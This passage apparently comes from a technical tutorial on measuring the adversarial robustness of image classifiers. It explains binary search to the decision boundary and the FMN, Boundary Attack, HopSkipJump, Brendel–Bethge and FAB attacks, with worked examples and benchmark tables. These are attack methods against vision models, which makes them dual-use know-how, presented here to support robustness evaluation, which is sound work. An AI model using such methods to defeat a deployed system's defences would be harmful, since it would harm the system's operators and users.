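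Across the defended models that Croce and Hein tested under L-infinity, the best fixed-step version of PGD gave an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. Changing only the loss lowered the estimate by more than four points. The margin loss and DLR had almost the same average, but on individual models the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, however, cross-entropy was stronger than the margin loss, leaving accuracy at 93.2% after 40 steps, compared with 94.0%.

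## Finding the decision boundary along a line by binary search

In the parabola example, PGD's perturbation was 0.2 when 0.15 would have been enough. Binary search can correct this with little computation by finding where the label changes along the straight line from the original input to the adversarial example. It uses only the model's final label, so it can be run after any attack.

### The algorithm

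Let x be an input that the model classifies correctly and x′ an adversarial example. A number t from 0 to 1 marks a position on the line between them, x + t(x′ − x). The search starts with low = 0 and high = 1, and Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, give it in essentially this form:

1. Query the model at the midpoint, m = (low + high) / 2.
2. If the label is wrong, set high to m. If it is correct, set low to m.
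3. Repeat until high − low is no larger than the tolerance.
4. Return the point at high.

When the search starts, the model classifies the point at low correctly and the point at high incorrectly, and step 2 preserves this invariant. The label must therefore change somewhere between the two points. The search returns the point at high because, of the two, only that one is an adversarial example.

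Each query halves the interval, so the number of queries is

log₂(length / tolerance), rounded up

For an adversarial example at distance 8 and a tolerance of 0.01, the ratio of distance to tolerance is 800 and the search takes 10 queries. Making the tolerance a thousand times smaller would add only 10 more queries.

In the parabola example, the line runs from (0.6, 0.3) to PGD's result, (0.44, 0.1). The label is correct as long as the score is positive:

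| Query | t | Point | Score | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (0.52, 0.2) | 0.054 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | (0.48, 0.15) | 0.004 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | (0.46, 0.125) | −0.009 | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.8125 | (0.47, 0.1375) | −0.0035 | 0.75 to 0.8125 |

Four queries reduce the L-infinity size from 0.2 to 0.1625. Further queries would reduce it to about 0.156, where the line crosses the boundary, but no lower. The nearest boundary point, (0.5, 0.15), is not on this line, and binary search cannot correct the line's direction.

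The invariant also depends on the model always giving the same label for the same input. Some classifiers have random outputs, and a single misleading answer makes the search discard the half that contains the boundary. If each of 10 answers independently had a 5% chance of being misleading, the search would go wrong about 40% of the time. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts Chen and colleagues' attack to such classifiers.

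### When the line crosses the boundary more than once

Suppose the line has length 1 and its points are adversarial between 0.2 and 0.3 and again beyond 0.6. The first query is at 0.5, where the model gives the correct label, so the search discards everything below 0.5, including the nearer adversarial stretch. The next queries are at 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and the search converges to 0.6. The invariant holds throughout, but it guarantees only that the label changes between the two ends, not that the search has found the nearest change. The result is a valid upper bound on the minimal distance, but it is three times the distance to the nearest adversarial point on the line.

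A linear scan avoids this error by testing points at regular intervals, starting near the original input and stopping at the first wrong label. It finds every adversarial stretch longer than its step. With a step of 0.01, it would find the stretch at 0.2 after about 20 queries. But the number of queries grows in proportion to the distance, and scanning a line of length 8 at this step could take 800.

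*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) combines the two methods. It scans outwards until the label changes, then runs a binary search inside the last interval. In the example, a scan with a step of 0.05 reaches the adversarial point 0.25 on its fifth query, and six halvings then shrink the last interval to less than 0.001. The total is 11 queries, one more than plain binary search needs at the same tolerance, and the answer is 0.2 instead of 0.6. If the first adversarial stretch were farther out, the scan could take up to 20 queries. A PGD run with restarts takes hundreds, so a coarse scan is usually worth the extra queries.

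Cheng and colleagues use the full scan only for their attack's starting direction. Later directions differ only slightly from earlier ones, so the search starts from the previous distance and increases or decreases it by 1% at a time until the label changes. *Sign-OPT* (2019), which builds on their attack, notes in a footnote that binary search alone works only in a small local region. The local search takes fewer queries than the full scan, but it will miss a separate adversarial stretch much closer to the original input.

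Scanning positions along the line can also fail. One attack in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) had to find a point on a line that passed two of a defence's checks at once. Testing 1,000 positions sometimes missed the point because it was less than 0.0001 of the way along the line. The evaluators switched to binary search, which can get that close to the start of the line in about 14 queries.

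In a targeted attack, the search can stop at a boundary that is not the closest one to the original image. Suppose that the line from a picture of a cat to a picture of a truck passes through a stretch that the model labels "dog". A search that counts only "truck" as success stops at the boundary between dog and truck. This gives a valid targeted example, but an evaluator who wants the untargeted distance should count any wrong label as success, so that the search can continue to the closer boundary between cat and dog. *Closing the Gap* (2023) describes such third-class boundaries on CIFAR-10 images.

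### Shrinking a box under L-infinity

Moving along the line scales every coordinate of the perturbation by the same factor. Under L-infinity, only the largest change determines the perturbation's size, so shrinking the smaller ones is unnecessary. Chen and colleagues therefore clip the perturbation instead of blending the two images. They limit each coordinate of the perturbation to the range from −r to r, and use binary search to find the smallest radius r at which the label is still wrong.

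Blending reduces the perturbation (0.3, −0.1, 0.02) to an L-infinity size of 0.1 by dividing every entry by three, which gives (0.1, −0.033, 0.007). Clipping to the same size gives (0.1, −0.1, 0.02), which keeps the two smaller changes in full. Because clipping preserves more of the original perturbation, the label will often stay wrong at a smaller radius. The path back to the original input is now a bent line, but the invariant and the number of queries are the same.

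Blending sometimes finds a smaller perturbation than clipping. In the parabola example, blending reaches the boundary at a size of 0.156 and clipping at 0.186. Clipping leaves x₁ at 0.44 while it reduces the change to x₂, whereas blending also moves x₁ back towards 0.5, where the score is lowest. An evaluator can run both searches in about 20 queries total and keep the smaller result.

### Rounding to real pixel values

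Ordinary image files store each brightness value as one of 256 levels, spaced 1/255 (about 0.004) apart. Binary search produces values between these levels. Rounding moves each value by up to half a level, which can shift a CIFAR-10 image by up to 0.11 in L2 distance, more than ten times a tolerance of 0.01. Because the returned point lies only just past the boundary, rounding can easily move it back to the correctly classified side.

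The evaluator therefore has to query the model again on the rounded image and remeasure the perturbation. If the label has reverted, a slightly larger t may fix it. Rounding every midpoint before querying it is more reliable, because the invariant then holds for real images from the start.

Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, note that 1/255 is the smallest step possible in practice, but allow finer steps in a theoretical white-box evaluation. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, they measured a mean L-infinity distance of 0.0052, or about 1.3 steps of 1/255. A stored image cannot change by less than one such step, so rounding could shift many of the individual distances by a large fraction. Published distances are comparable only if the evaluations handled rounding in the same way.

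### Starting, returning and trimming

Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, two decision-based attacks that move along the decision boundary, need a starting point that the model misclassifies. According to *Decision-based attacks*, in the documentation for the attack library Foolbox, Boundary Attack by default blends the image with random noise until the label changes. It tries up to 1,000 blending levels and 1,000 noise images. HopSkipJump starts with a similar blend and uses binary search to move it to the boundary.

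HopSkipJump also runs a binary search after every step, because each step moves the point off the boundary and the attack's next calculation is accurate only close to it. For an input with d numbers, Chen and colleagues set the search's tolerance, as a fraction of the line, to d^(−3/2) under L2 and d^(−2) under L-infinity. This is fine enough that each search on a CIFAR-10 image takes 18 queries under L2 and 24 under L-infinity.

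Binary search queries add up over a long attack. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, count the large number of queries as a drawback of attacks that compare directions by their distance to the boundary. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that binary search usually takes about 20 queries per direction for a precision of 0.001. Its method tests two directions at the same distance and drops one as soon as it fails to change the label, which avoids measuring a poor direction precisely. It also mixes halving the distance with small reductions, because halving often fails once the distance is close to its minimum.

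*Triangle Attack* (2021) does not return to the boundary at all. In its experiments, adding binary search to each iteration under a fixed query limit lowered the success rate, and more search steps lowered it further, because each query used for precision left one fewer for finding a better direction. This is a good reason to limit binary search during an attack, but not to skip one final search, which takes only 10 or 20 queries.

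A final binary search can shrink the perturbation found by any attack. It helps most with attacks like PGD, which tend to use the whole perturbation budget. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) computed perturbations on a substitute model, then used binary search to find the smallest multiple of each that still worked. Foolbox's Pointwise attack runs a separate binary search on each input value. This can remove unnecessary changes, but each search takes 8 queries to distinguish 256 levels, so one pass over a CIFAR-10 image would take about 24,600 queries.

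Schott and colleagues' Latent Descent attack uses binary search twice. Their classifier has a separate generative model for each digit, and it picks the digit whose model best explains the image. The attack works as follows:

1. Find the most likely wrong digit, and the image that this digit's model would generate to match the current one.
2. Move 1% of the way towards that image, and repeat from step 1 until the label changes.
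3. Run 10 steps of binary search inside the last 1% interval.
4. Run another binary search from the resulting point back towards the original image.

Step 3 narrows the last interval by a factor of 1,024, but only along the attack's path. That path can bend because the attack moves towards a new image at each iteration. Step 4 therefore searches the straight line back to the original image, which may cross the boundary at a smaller distance.

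Siedel and colleagues avoid most trimming by taking very small PGD steps and stopping at the first change of label, which amounts to a linear scan along the attack's path. With larger steps, the measured distances were all too high and clustered at multiples of the step size, while smaller steps took longer. They settled on a step of 0.0003 under L-infinity and 0.005 under L2. For an adversarially trained model with a mean L2 distance of 1.78, that means at least 356 steps for an average image, and they had to raise the limit from 500 steps to 10,000. They also found that the PGD versions in a popular toolbox did not stop when the label changed, so their perturbation sizes reflected the budget rather than the distance to the boundary.

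### Searching over the budget instead

Binary search can also be run over the budget, to estimate the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds. The evaluator runs PGD at some budget, then lowers the budget if the attack succeeds and raises it if the attack fails. Each test is a complete attack that can find a new direction, whereas a test along a line is a single query. A PGD run with 20 steps and 10 restarts takes about 400 queries, so 10 rounds of the search take about 4,000.

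The extra computation removes the risk of missing a separate adversarial interval, because an adversarial example within one budget is also within every larger budget. As the budget grows, the correct answer to whether one exists therefore changes from "no" to "yes" only once. But PGD may fail even when an adversarial example exists. In the parabola example, PGD with ten steps of 0.01 failed at a budget of 0.2, so the search would have moved to larger budgets when it should have moved to smaller ones. The upper end of the final interval is a valid bound because an attack succeeded there, but the lower end is not guaranteed to be one, since a failed attack doesn't rule out an adversarial example.

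*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) used such a search to compare fixed-budget attacks with attacks that look for the smallest perturbation directly. It allowed 10 search steps and a total of 2,000 queries per image. Split evenly, that leaves 200 queries for each perturbation budget tested, or 100 PGD steps with no restarts. This might not be enough for a model like ViT-B/16, which lost most of its measured robustness between 10 and 200 steps.

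### Adjusting the radius during one run

The Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) attack removes the outer loop. Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, change the radius ε after every gradient step, so the attack searches for a direction and a distance at the same time. Each iteration does the following:

1. Compute the margin, the correct class's lead over the runner-up, and its gradient.
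2. If the attack has not yet found an adversarial example, set ε to the current perturbation size plus the margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient.
3. If the attack has found one before but the current point is not adversarial, increase ε by a fraction γ.
4. If the current point is adversarial, save it if it is the smallest so far and reduce ε by the fraction γ, making sure that ε is no larger than the best size found.
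5. Take a gradient step that lowers the margin, project the result back to radius ε and clip it to the valid pixel range.

The estimate in step 2 uses the distance formula for linear classifiers, so it is exact only when the boundary is flat. On the curved boundary of the parabola example, the estimate starts at 0.25/3 ≈ 0.083, below the true L-infinity distance of 0.15, and the attack has to correct it in later steps. Once the attack has found an adversarial example, ε moves up and down around the boundary. The fraction γ starts at 0.05 or 0.3 in the paper's experiments and shrinks to 0.0001, so these movements shrink too.

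A run of 1,000 iterations takes about 2,000 queries, but most of the progress comes much earlier. On seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, Pintor and colleagues counted the iterations FMN needed to get within 10% of its 1,000-iteration result. In the untargeted tests, this took 5 to 22 iterations under L-infinity and 7 to 190 under L2. Under L1 it took up to 631, so stopping early is not always safe.

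FMN was about as accurate as the best competing attacks under L-infinity and L2, and often more accurate under L1. On three robust CIFAR-10 models, its median L-infinity distances were 0.032, 0.040 and 0.024, and the lowest competing medians were 0.032, 0.041 and 0.024. But on one robust MNIST model, its median L2 distance was 0.94 and a competitor's was 0.79, so FMN overstated the median distance by at least 19%.

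Pintor and colleagues got these figures by trying six settings from two starting points and keeping the smallest perturbation for each image. When they used the same settings for every image, FMN's median on that MNIST model rose from 0.94 to 1.56, but on the first CIFAR-10 model it rose only from 0.032 to 0.034. So a single run can be nearly as good as twelve or much worse, depending on the model.

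Pintor and colleagues also compared FMN with PGD on two ImageNet models, allowing each attack 1,000 queries by their count. The table shows the share of images on which each attack succeeded within the budget:

| Norm and budget | ResNet-18: PGD | ResNet-18: FMN | VGG-16: PGD | VGG-16: FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, 1.0 | 31.4% | 38.4% | 30.4% | 39.8% |
| L2, 0.15 | 61.7% | 65.8% | 61.4% | 66.2% |
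| L-infinity, 0.0004 | 51.0% | 55.2% | 49.0% | 49.0% |

FMN matched or beat PGD in every case, even though PGD was given the budget in advance. But the L-infinity budget is only a tenth of a brightness level, so rounding pixels to whole brightness levels would erase every perturbation in that row.

FMN returns a distance for each image, so one run over a test set estimates the whole robustness curve, while a PGD run gives one point on it. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) extends FMN by letting the evaluator change the loss, the step-size schedule and the optimiser, which is the rule that turns gradients into steps. It drops the linear estimate in step 2, which had saved queries early on but made little difference to the final result. An automatic search then chooses the settings that give the smallest median perturbation. On 12 robust models, the tuned attack found smaller perturbations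 than the comparison attacks. The search must start again for each new model, which brings back some of the repeated runs that FMN was designed to avoid.

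## Attacks that walk along the decision boundary

PGD and FMN start at or near the original input and search outwards for a wrong label. The Boundary Attack and its successors usually start from an input that the model already misclassifies, however far away it is, and follow the decision boundary towards the original. They keep an adversarial example throughout, so an evaluator can stop them at any time and still have a valid upper bound on the minimal distance. Several of them use only the model's final label, so misleading gradients cannot affect them, but they need far more queries than gradient attacks.

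### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues designed the Boundary Attack for L2 distances. It works as follows:

1. Draw images of random noise until the model gives one a different label from the original's, and start there. For a targeted attack, start from an image that the model assigns to the target class.
2. Take a small step in a random direction, then rescale the perturbation to its previous length. The point has now moved sideways on a sphere centred on the original.
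3. Take a small step straight towards the original.
4. If the label is still wrong, keep the new point. If not, return to the previous one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until only negligible inward steps succeed.

The parabola example shows one round. The original input is (0.6, 0.3), and the label is correct while x₂ + 10(x₁ − 0.5)² − 0.15 is positive. Suppose that the attack has reached (0.44, 0.1), at an L2 distance of 0.256. In two dimensions the sphere is a circle, so there are only two sideways directions:

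- **Left.** A step of about 0.05 leads to (0.405, 0.134). The score there is 0.075, so the label is correct and the attack rejects the step.
- **Right.** A step of the same length leads to (0.481, 0.073), where the score is −0.073. Moving 10% of the way towards the original then gives (0.493, 0.096). The score is still negative, at −0.054, so the attack keeps this point.

The distance has fallen from 0.256 to 0.230. The true minimum is 0.173.

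Both step sizes are fractions of the current distance, and the attack keeps adjusting them. It checks the label after the sideways step alone and aims for about half of these steps to stay adversarial, because close to a flat boundary, half of all random directions lead to each side. If far fewer than half succeed, the step is too long for the boundary to count as flat, and the attack shortens it. If about half or more succeed, it lengthens the step. The attack adjusts the inward step separately to meet a target such as a 25% success rate for the whole move.

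The inward step must eventually shrink towards zero. At the closest point of a flat boundary, the sphere only touches the boundary and the rest of it lies on the correctly classified side, so no further move can succeed. The same can happen at a point that is closer than its neighbours but not the closest overall. When Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on one image, it ended at two different minima. They describe the two distances as similar, but by their figures one was about 1.5 times the other, so a single run can noticeably overstate the distance to the boundary.

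### How it compares with gradient attacks

Brendel and colleagues' comparison of FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack also included the Boundary Attack. It used 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet. The last three columns below convert the scores (median squared L2 length per input value) to ordinary lengths, as multiples of the Boundary Attack's length:

| Model | Boundary Attack score | FGSM length | DeepFool length | Carlini–Wagner length |
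|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 | 1.09 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 | 1.02 | 1.16 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 | 0.81 | 1.40 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 | 0.87 | 1.48 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.9 | 0.89 | 1.08 |

The Boundary Attack ranked first on CIFAR-10 and second everywhere else, even though it used only the model's output labels. The comparison may slightly favor it, because the Carlini–Wagner attack ran with its default settings. For targeted attacks, it was compared only with Carlini–Wagner, and its perturbations were 5% longer on CIFAR-10, 16% longer on MNIST and 32% longer on VGG-19.

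These results took many queries. On ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images, the Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million queries per image, compared with 32,000 for Carlini–Wagner and 44 for DeepFool. It needs so many because a random sideways step in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the most useful direction.

The perturbation shrinks most in the early queries. In one of Brendel and colleagues' examples, its length fell by a factor of about 56 in the first 8,300 queries, but only by a factor of 6 in the next 192,000. A few thousand queries can therefore produce an image that looks unchanged to a person, but estimating the minimal distance accurately takes many more.

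### HopSkipJump

A rejected step shows that its direction leads to the correctly classified side, but the Boundary Attack throws this information away. Chen and colleagues designed HopSkipJump to use it. Each iteration has four parts:

1. Move the current point to the boundary by binary search.
2. Query the model at many random points around it, and use the labels to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it.
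3. Step along the normal into the misclassified region.
4. Return to the boundary by binary search, this time along the line from the new point to the original.

For the estimate in part 2, the attack draws B random directions u₁ to u_B of length 1 and moves a small distance r in each. Let φ_b be 1 if the model's label at the point x + r·u_b is wrong and −1 if it is correct, and let φ̄ be the average of these values. The estimate is

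v = (1 / (B − 1)) · Σ (φ_b − φ̄) u_b

Directions that lead to a wrong label count positively and the others negatively. The components parallel to the boundary mostly cancel out, leaving the normal component.

At a boundary point of the linear classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, an attack tests steps to the right, left, up and down. Left and down lower the score and give the wrong label, while right and up give the correct one. The weighted sum of the directions therefore points along (−1, −1), or (−0.71, −0.71) at length 1. This estimate from four labels is close to the true normal, (−0.6, −0.8), with a cosine similarity of 0.99.

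Images have far more dimensions, so the estimate is much rougher. *PopSkipJump* derives an approximate formula for its accuracy. For a deterministic classifier with d input values and a point exactly on the boundary, the formula reduces to

expected cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + π(d − 1) / (2B))

HopSkipJump uses 100√t directions in iteration t. On a CIFAR-10 image, the expected cosine is about 0.14 in the first iteration and about 0.34 in the fortieth. A single random direction would typically have a cosine of 0.02.

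If the radius r is too large, the boundary's curvature biases the estimate, but if it is too small, nearly all the points fall on the same side, because binary search never lands exactly on the boundary. Chen and colleagues set r to the current distance divided by d. Subtracting φ̄ reduces the random error when the points are split unevenly between the two sides.

The step in part 3 starts at the current distance divided by √t, and the attack halves it until the new point is adversarial. Under L2 the step follows v, and under L-infinity it follows the sign of v, as in FGSM. Chen and colleagues prove that a version with exact gradients and a step that shrinks slightly faster converges to a point where the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary. The closest boundary point has this property, but other points can too, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the attack finds the minimal distance.

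The table shows median L2 distances after three numbers of queries, with the Boundary Attack's figure first and HopSkipJump's second. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 images for each of the small datasets and 100 for ImageNet:

| Model and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 6.14 / 2.46 | 5.45 / 1.67 | 1.50 / 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, untargeted | 2.78 / 0.56 | 2.34 / 0.21 | 0.27 / 0.13 |
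| ImageNet ResNet-50, untargeted | 36.86 / 9.75 | 31.95 / 2.30 | 2.71 / 0.84 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, targeted | 87.49 / 71.99 | 82.91 / 38.79 | 40.92 / 10.95 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, HopSkipJump did better with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. On MNIST, the two were almost equal by 20,000 queries. HopSkipJump's advantage was larger under the L-infinity norm, which the Boundary Attack was not designed for. On CIFAR-10, about 70% of HopSkipJump's perturbations were within 8/255 after 1,000 queries, and the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 to match that.

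Even HopSkipJump takes much more computation than a gradient attack. At 20,000 queries per image, it takes as much as 50 PGD evaluations of 20 steps and 10 restarts each. On a CIFAR-10 image, those queries allow only about 40 iterations, because nearly all of them are used to estimate normals to the decision boundary.

### Why masked gradients do not stop label-only attacks

Multiplying a model's scores by 30 can make its loss gradients so small that they round to zero, but it doesn't change the predicted labels. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump use only those labels, so they would follow the same path as before.

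Brendel and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack worked on two networks trained with defensive distillation, where FGSM had failed. Its median perturbation was 8% larger than on the ordinary network for MNIST and 52% larger for CIFAR-10. The distilled networks were trained separately, so their boundaries could be somewhat farther away, but nowhere near as far as FGSM's failure would suggest. Chen and colleagues report that HopSkipJump, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, succeeded on a distilled MNIST network 86% of the time with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000.

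Label-only attacks can also do better than gradient attacks on adversarially trained models. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, again at a budget of 0.3, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of images with 50,000 queries, while the basic iterative method, which had access to every weight in the network, succeeded on 7.4%.

### Where label-only attacks fail

**Randomised models.** A misleading label not only derails binary search but also adds noise to the estimated normal. *PopSkipJump* measured the combined effect on MNIST by replacing a share of the model's answers with random wrong labels:

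| Share of answers changed | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of 3 queries | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

The figures are median perturbation sizes. Changing one answer in twenty made HopSkipJump's median almost four times as large. Sending every query three times helped, but it tripled the number of queries and was still not enough at 10% noise.

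PopSkipJump replaces binary search with a statistical model of how the chance of a correct label varies along the line. It chooses each query to be as informative as possible, estimates the noise near the boundary, and then draws enough random points to offset it. At 5% noise, this took about 35% more queries than HopSkipJump. On several published defences that rely on randomness, PopSkipJump did as well as HopSkipJump did on the same models without the defence, so the randomness had hindered HopSkipJump without making the models noticeably more robust.

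Some kinds of randomness disrupt the attack less. Chen and colleagues used HopSkipJump against a defence that classifies many random points around an input and returns the majority label. With 2,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 82% of images at an L-infinity budget of 0.3. A majority vote is stable except near the boundary, where Chen and colleagues had to make their binary search coarser to keep the attack working.

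**Too few queries.** After 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack's median distance was 2.78, at least 21 times the true median, since HopSkipJump later found 0.13. A test in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Reddy, Pant and colleagues, 2020) shows how such an overestimate can mislead. Reddy, Pant and colleagues had built networks that imitate how the eye samples an image, and wanted to rule out gradient masking. They reasoned that if the gradients are sound, a gradient attack should beat a label-only attack.

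Reddy and colleagues took one picture of a panda and tried to make the networks label it a shark, using 5 steps of PGD and 1,000 steps of the Boundary Attack. On the two new networks, the Boundary Attack's reported distances were about 140 and 300 times as large as PGD's, which they took as further evidence against gradient masking. But the Boundary Attack had started from a photograph of a shark, and 1,000 steps were far too few for it to get close to the panda. In Brendel and colleagues' own targeted example, a picture that began as a Dalmatian needed about 10,000 queries before people could clearly see the cat it was approaching. PGD would probably have found the smaller distance even if the networks' gradients were partly masked, so the panda result is almost no evidence either way, although Reddy and colleagues had other checks.

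An attack that walks downhill from a bad starting point can end at a boundary point far from the closest one. Chen and colleagues think this partly explains why their targeted attacks, which started from an arbitrary image of the target class, did so much worse than their untargeted ones. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, the median distance was 10.95 for targeted attacks and 0.84 for untargeted attacks. A targeted attack also has a harder task, so its true minimum distance may be larger. Running the attack from several starting images would show how much of the gap comes from the starting point.

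Chen and colleagues note that a defender could also hinder these attacks by having the model refuse repeated queries near the boundary, or return "unknown" when its confidence is low. An evaluator who has the model can turn off a query limit, but has to decide in advance whether "unknown" counts as a wrong label.

### Making label-only attacks faster

Later attacks mostly try to get more from each query. One way is to choose better random directions. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, added three biases to the Boundary Attack's sideways steps:

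- Smooth noise patterns replace independent changes to each pixel.
- Pixels change more where the current image differs most from the original.
- The gradient of a substitute model pulls the random directions towards its own.

Brunner and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and counted a success when the L2 distance fell below 25.89, a lenient threshold. With 15,000 queries, the ordinary Boundary Attack succeeded on 33% of images and the version with all three biases on 85%. Smooth noise alone raised the rate to 57%, the pixel mask alone to 44% and the substitute gradient alone to 38%. Most of the improvement therefore came from simple knowledge about images. The substitute model was too weak for its adversarial examples to work directly, but they could still use its gradient because a bad gradient only slows the attack down.

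Other attacks search for the direction in which the boundary is closest. To avoid a binary search for every direction, they test a slightly different direction at the shortest distance found so far. A wrong label there means the boundary is closer in the new direction. Ma and colleagues combined such comparisons with gradients from substitute models, which guide the search towards promising directions.

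Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, added momentum. Their attack keeps a running record of past moves and estimates the gradient at the direction they are leading towards, instead of at the current direction. Momentum suits this problem because each estimate is noisy, and combining many of them averages out some of the noise. They prove that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T iterations, under standard optimisation assumptions that a neural network need not satisfy. They report better query efficiency than 13 earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

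Two papers from 2026 narrow the search further. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* looks for the sign of the gradient, as used in FGSM, which leaves only two choices per pixel value. *GuidedRay* uses diversity to guide the search for directions in targeted attacks.

Most of this research assumes an outside attacker who cannot see the model and has to limit the number of queries. An evaluator usually has the weights, so the model's own gradients give better search directions than any substitute model would, unless those gradients are masked.

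### Following the boundary with gradients

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, kept the Boundary Attack's inward path but replaced its random steps with calculated ones. Evaluators know the result as the Brendel–Bethge attack. It starts from the closest image in the dataset that the model assigns to another class, then uses up to 10 steps of binary search to reach the boundary. Each later step solves a small optimisation problem. Among all steps δ from the current point z, the attack chooses the one that minimises the distance to the original,

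‖x − z − δ‖

subject to three conditions:

- The new image has valid pixel values.
- The new point lies on the boundary, according to a linear approximation of the margin at z.
- The step is no longer than a set limit, the trust region, within which the approximation should hold.

The norm can be L0, L1, L2 or L-infinity. The trust region is the only setting that needs tuning, and making it 100 times larger or smaller than the best value changed the results by less than 15%.

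The Brendel–Bethge attack takes its gradients near the boundary because they are more likely to be reliable there. One reason is that the two-class cross-entropy gradient contains the factor −1/(1 + eᶠ), which vanishes when the margin f is large but is −0.5 on the boundary, however confident the model is elsewhere. The attack avoids this factor by using the margin directly.

The 2019 study compared it with PGD and with a version of PGD that uses the Adam optimiser. It tried many settings for each attack and repeated each run five times, on 1,000 images per model. The table gives robust accuracy under untargeted L-infinity attacks, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

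| Model | Budget | PGD | PGD with Adam | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.33 | 60.1% | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| MNIST, provable defence | 0.15 | 76.5% | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 0.1 | 32.1% | 31.3% | 31.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.03 | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.0% |
| Small ImageNet images, logit pairing | 0.0015 | 53.3% | 53.5% | 42.5% |
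| ImageNet ResNet-50, no defence | 0.0006 | 51.0% | 50.2% | 37.0% |

The largest gains are on the two ImageNet models, but their budgets are less than half a brightness level, so rounding to integer pixel values would erase those perturbations. On MNIST, where rounding is not a problem, the attack lowered robust accuracy by up to 11 points more than ordinary PGD did. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, all three attacks gave nearly the same result. Under L2, the attack needed only about 10 to 20 queries to get close to its final result, a tiny fraction of what label-only attacks need.

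### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, took a different route. Their attack, FAB, starts at the original input, as DeepFool does, but keeps following the boundary after it has found a first adversarial example. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Approximate the boundary with each wrong class by a flat surface, using the scores and gradients at the current point. Choose the closest surface by the distance formula for linear classifiers.
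2. Find the point on this surface closest to the current point, and the point on it closest to the original. Both must have valid pixel values.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two, going slightly past the surface. The original's share is at most 10% in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments.
4. If the new point is adversarial, save it if it is the closest so far, then move 10% of the way back towards the original.

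After the last iteration, FAB makes three quick corrections along the line from its best example to the original input. DeepFool has no second projection and stops at the first wrong label.

In the parabola example, two iterations of FAB lead from the original point (0.6, 0.3) to (0.516, 0.147). The new point is adversarial and lies at an L2 distance of 0.175 from the original, 1% above the true minimum of 0.173. If the second iteration put no weight on the original point, it would end at a distance of 0.181.

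Croce and Hein compared FAB with PGD at five budgets per model. They used 100 restarts on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 10 on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, or 5 under L1. The table shows average robust accuracy:

| Norm | MNIST and CIFAR-10: PGD | MNIST and CIFAR-10: FAB | Restricted ImageNet: PGD | Restricted ImageNet: FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 49.5% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 38.1% |
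| L2 | 44.9% | 35.6% | 31.8% | 33.2% |
| L-infinity | 46.1% | 45.5% | 26.9% | 27.8% |

On average, FAB was much stronger than PGD under L1 and L2 on the small datasets, partly because PGD failed badly on one MNIST model with masked gradients. PGD was slightly stronger on Restricted ImageNet under L2 and L-infinity. FAB also failed in individual cases that don't show in the averages. In one L-infinity case on the small datasets, it left the model's robust accuracy 17 points higher than the best attack did.

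FAB gives a distance for each image, so one run covers all five budgets. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under L2 or L-infinity, the full FAB evaluation took 12,093 seconds and the PGD evaluation took 31,900, although PGD could have saved some time by skipping images it had already broken at smaller budgets. The basic version of FAB needs a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. So Croce and Hein added a version that considers one likely wrong class at a time.

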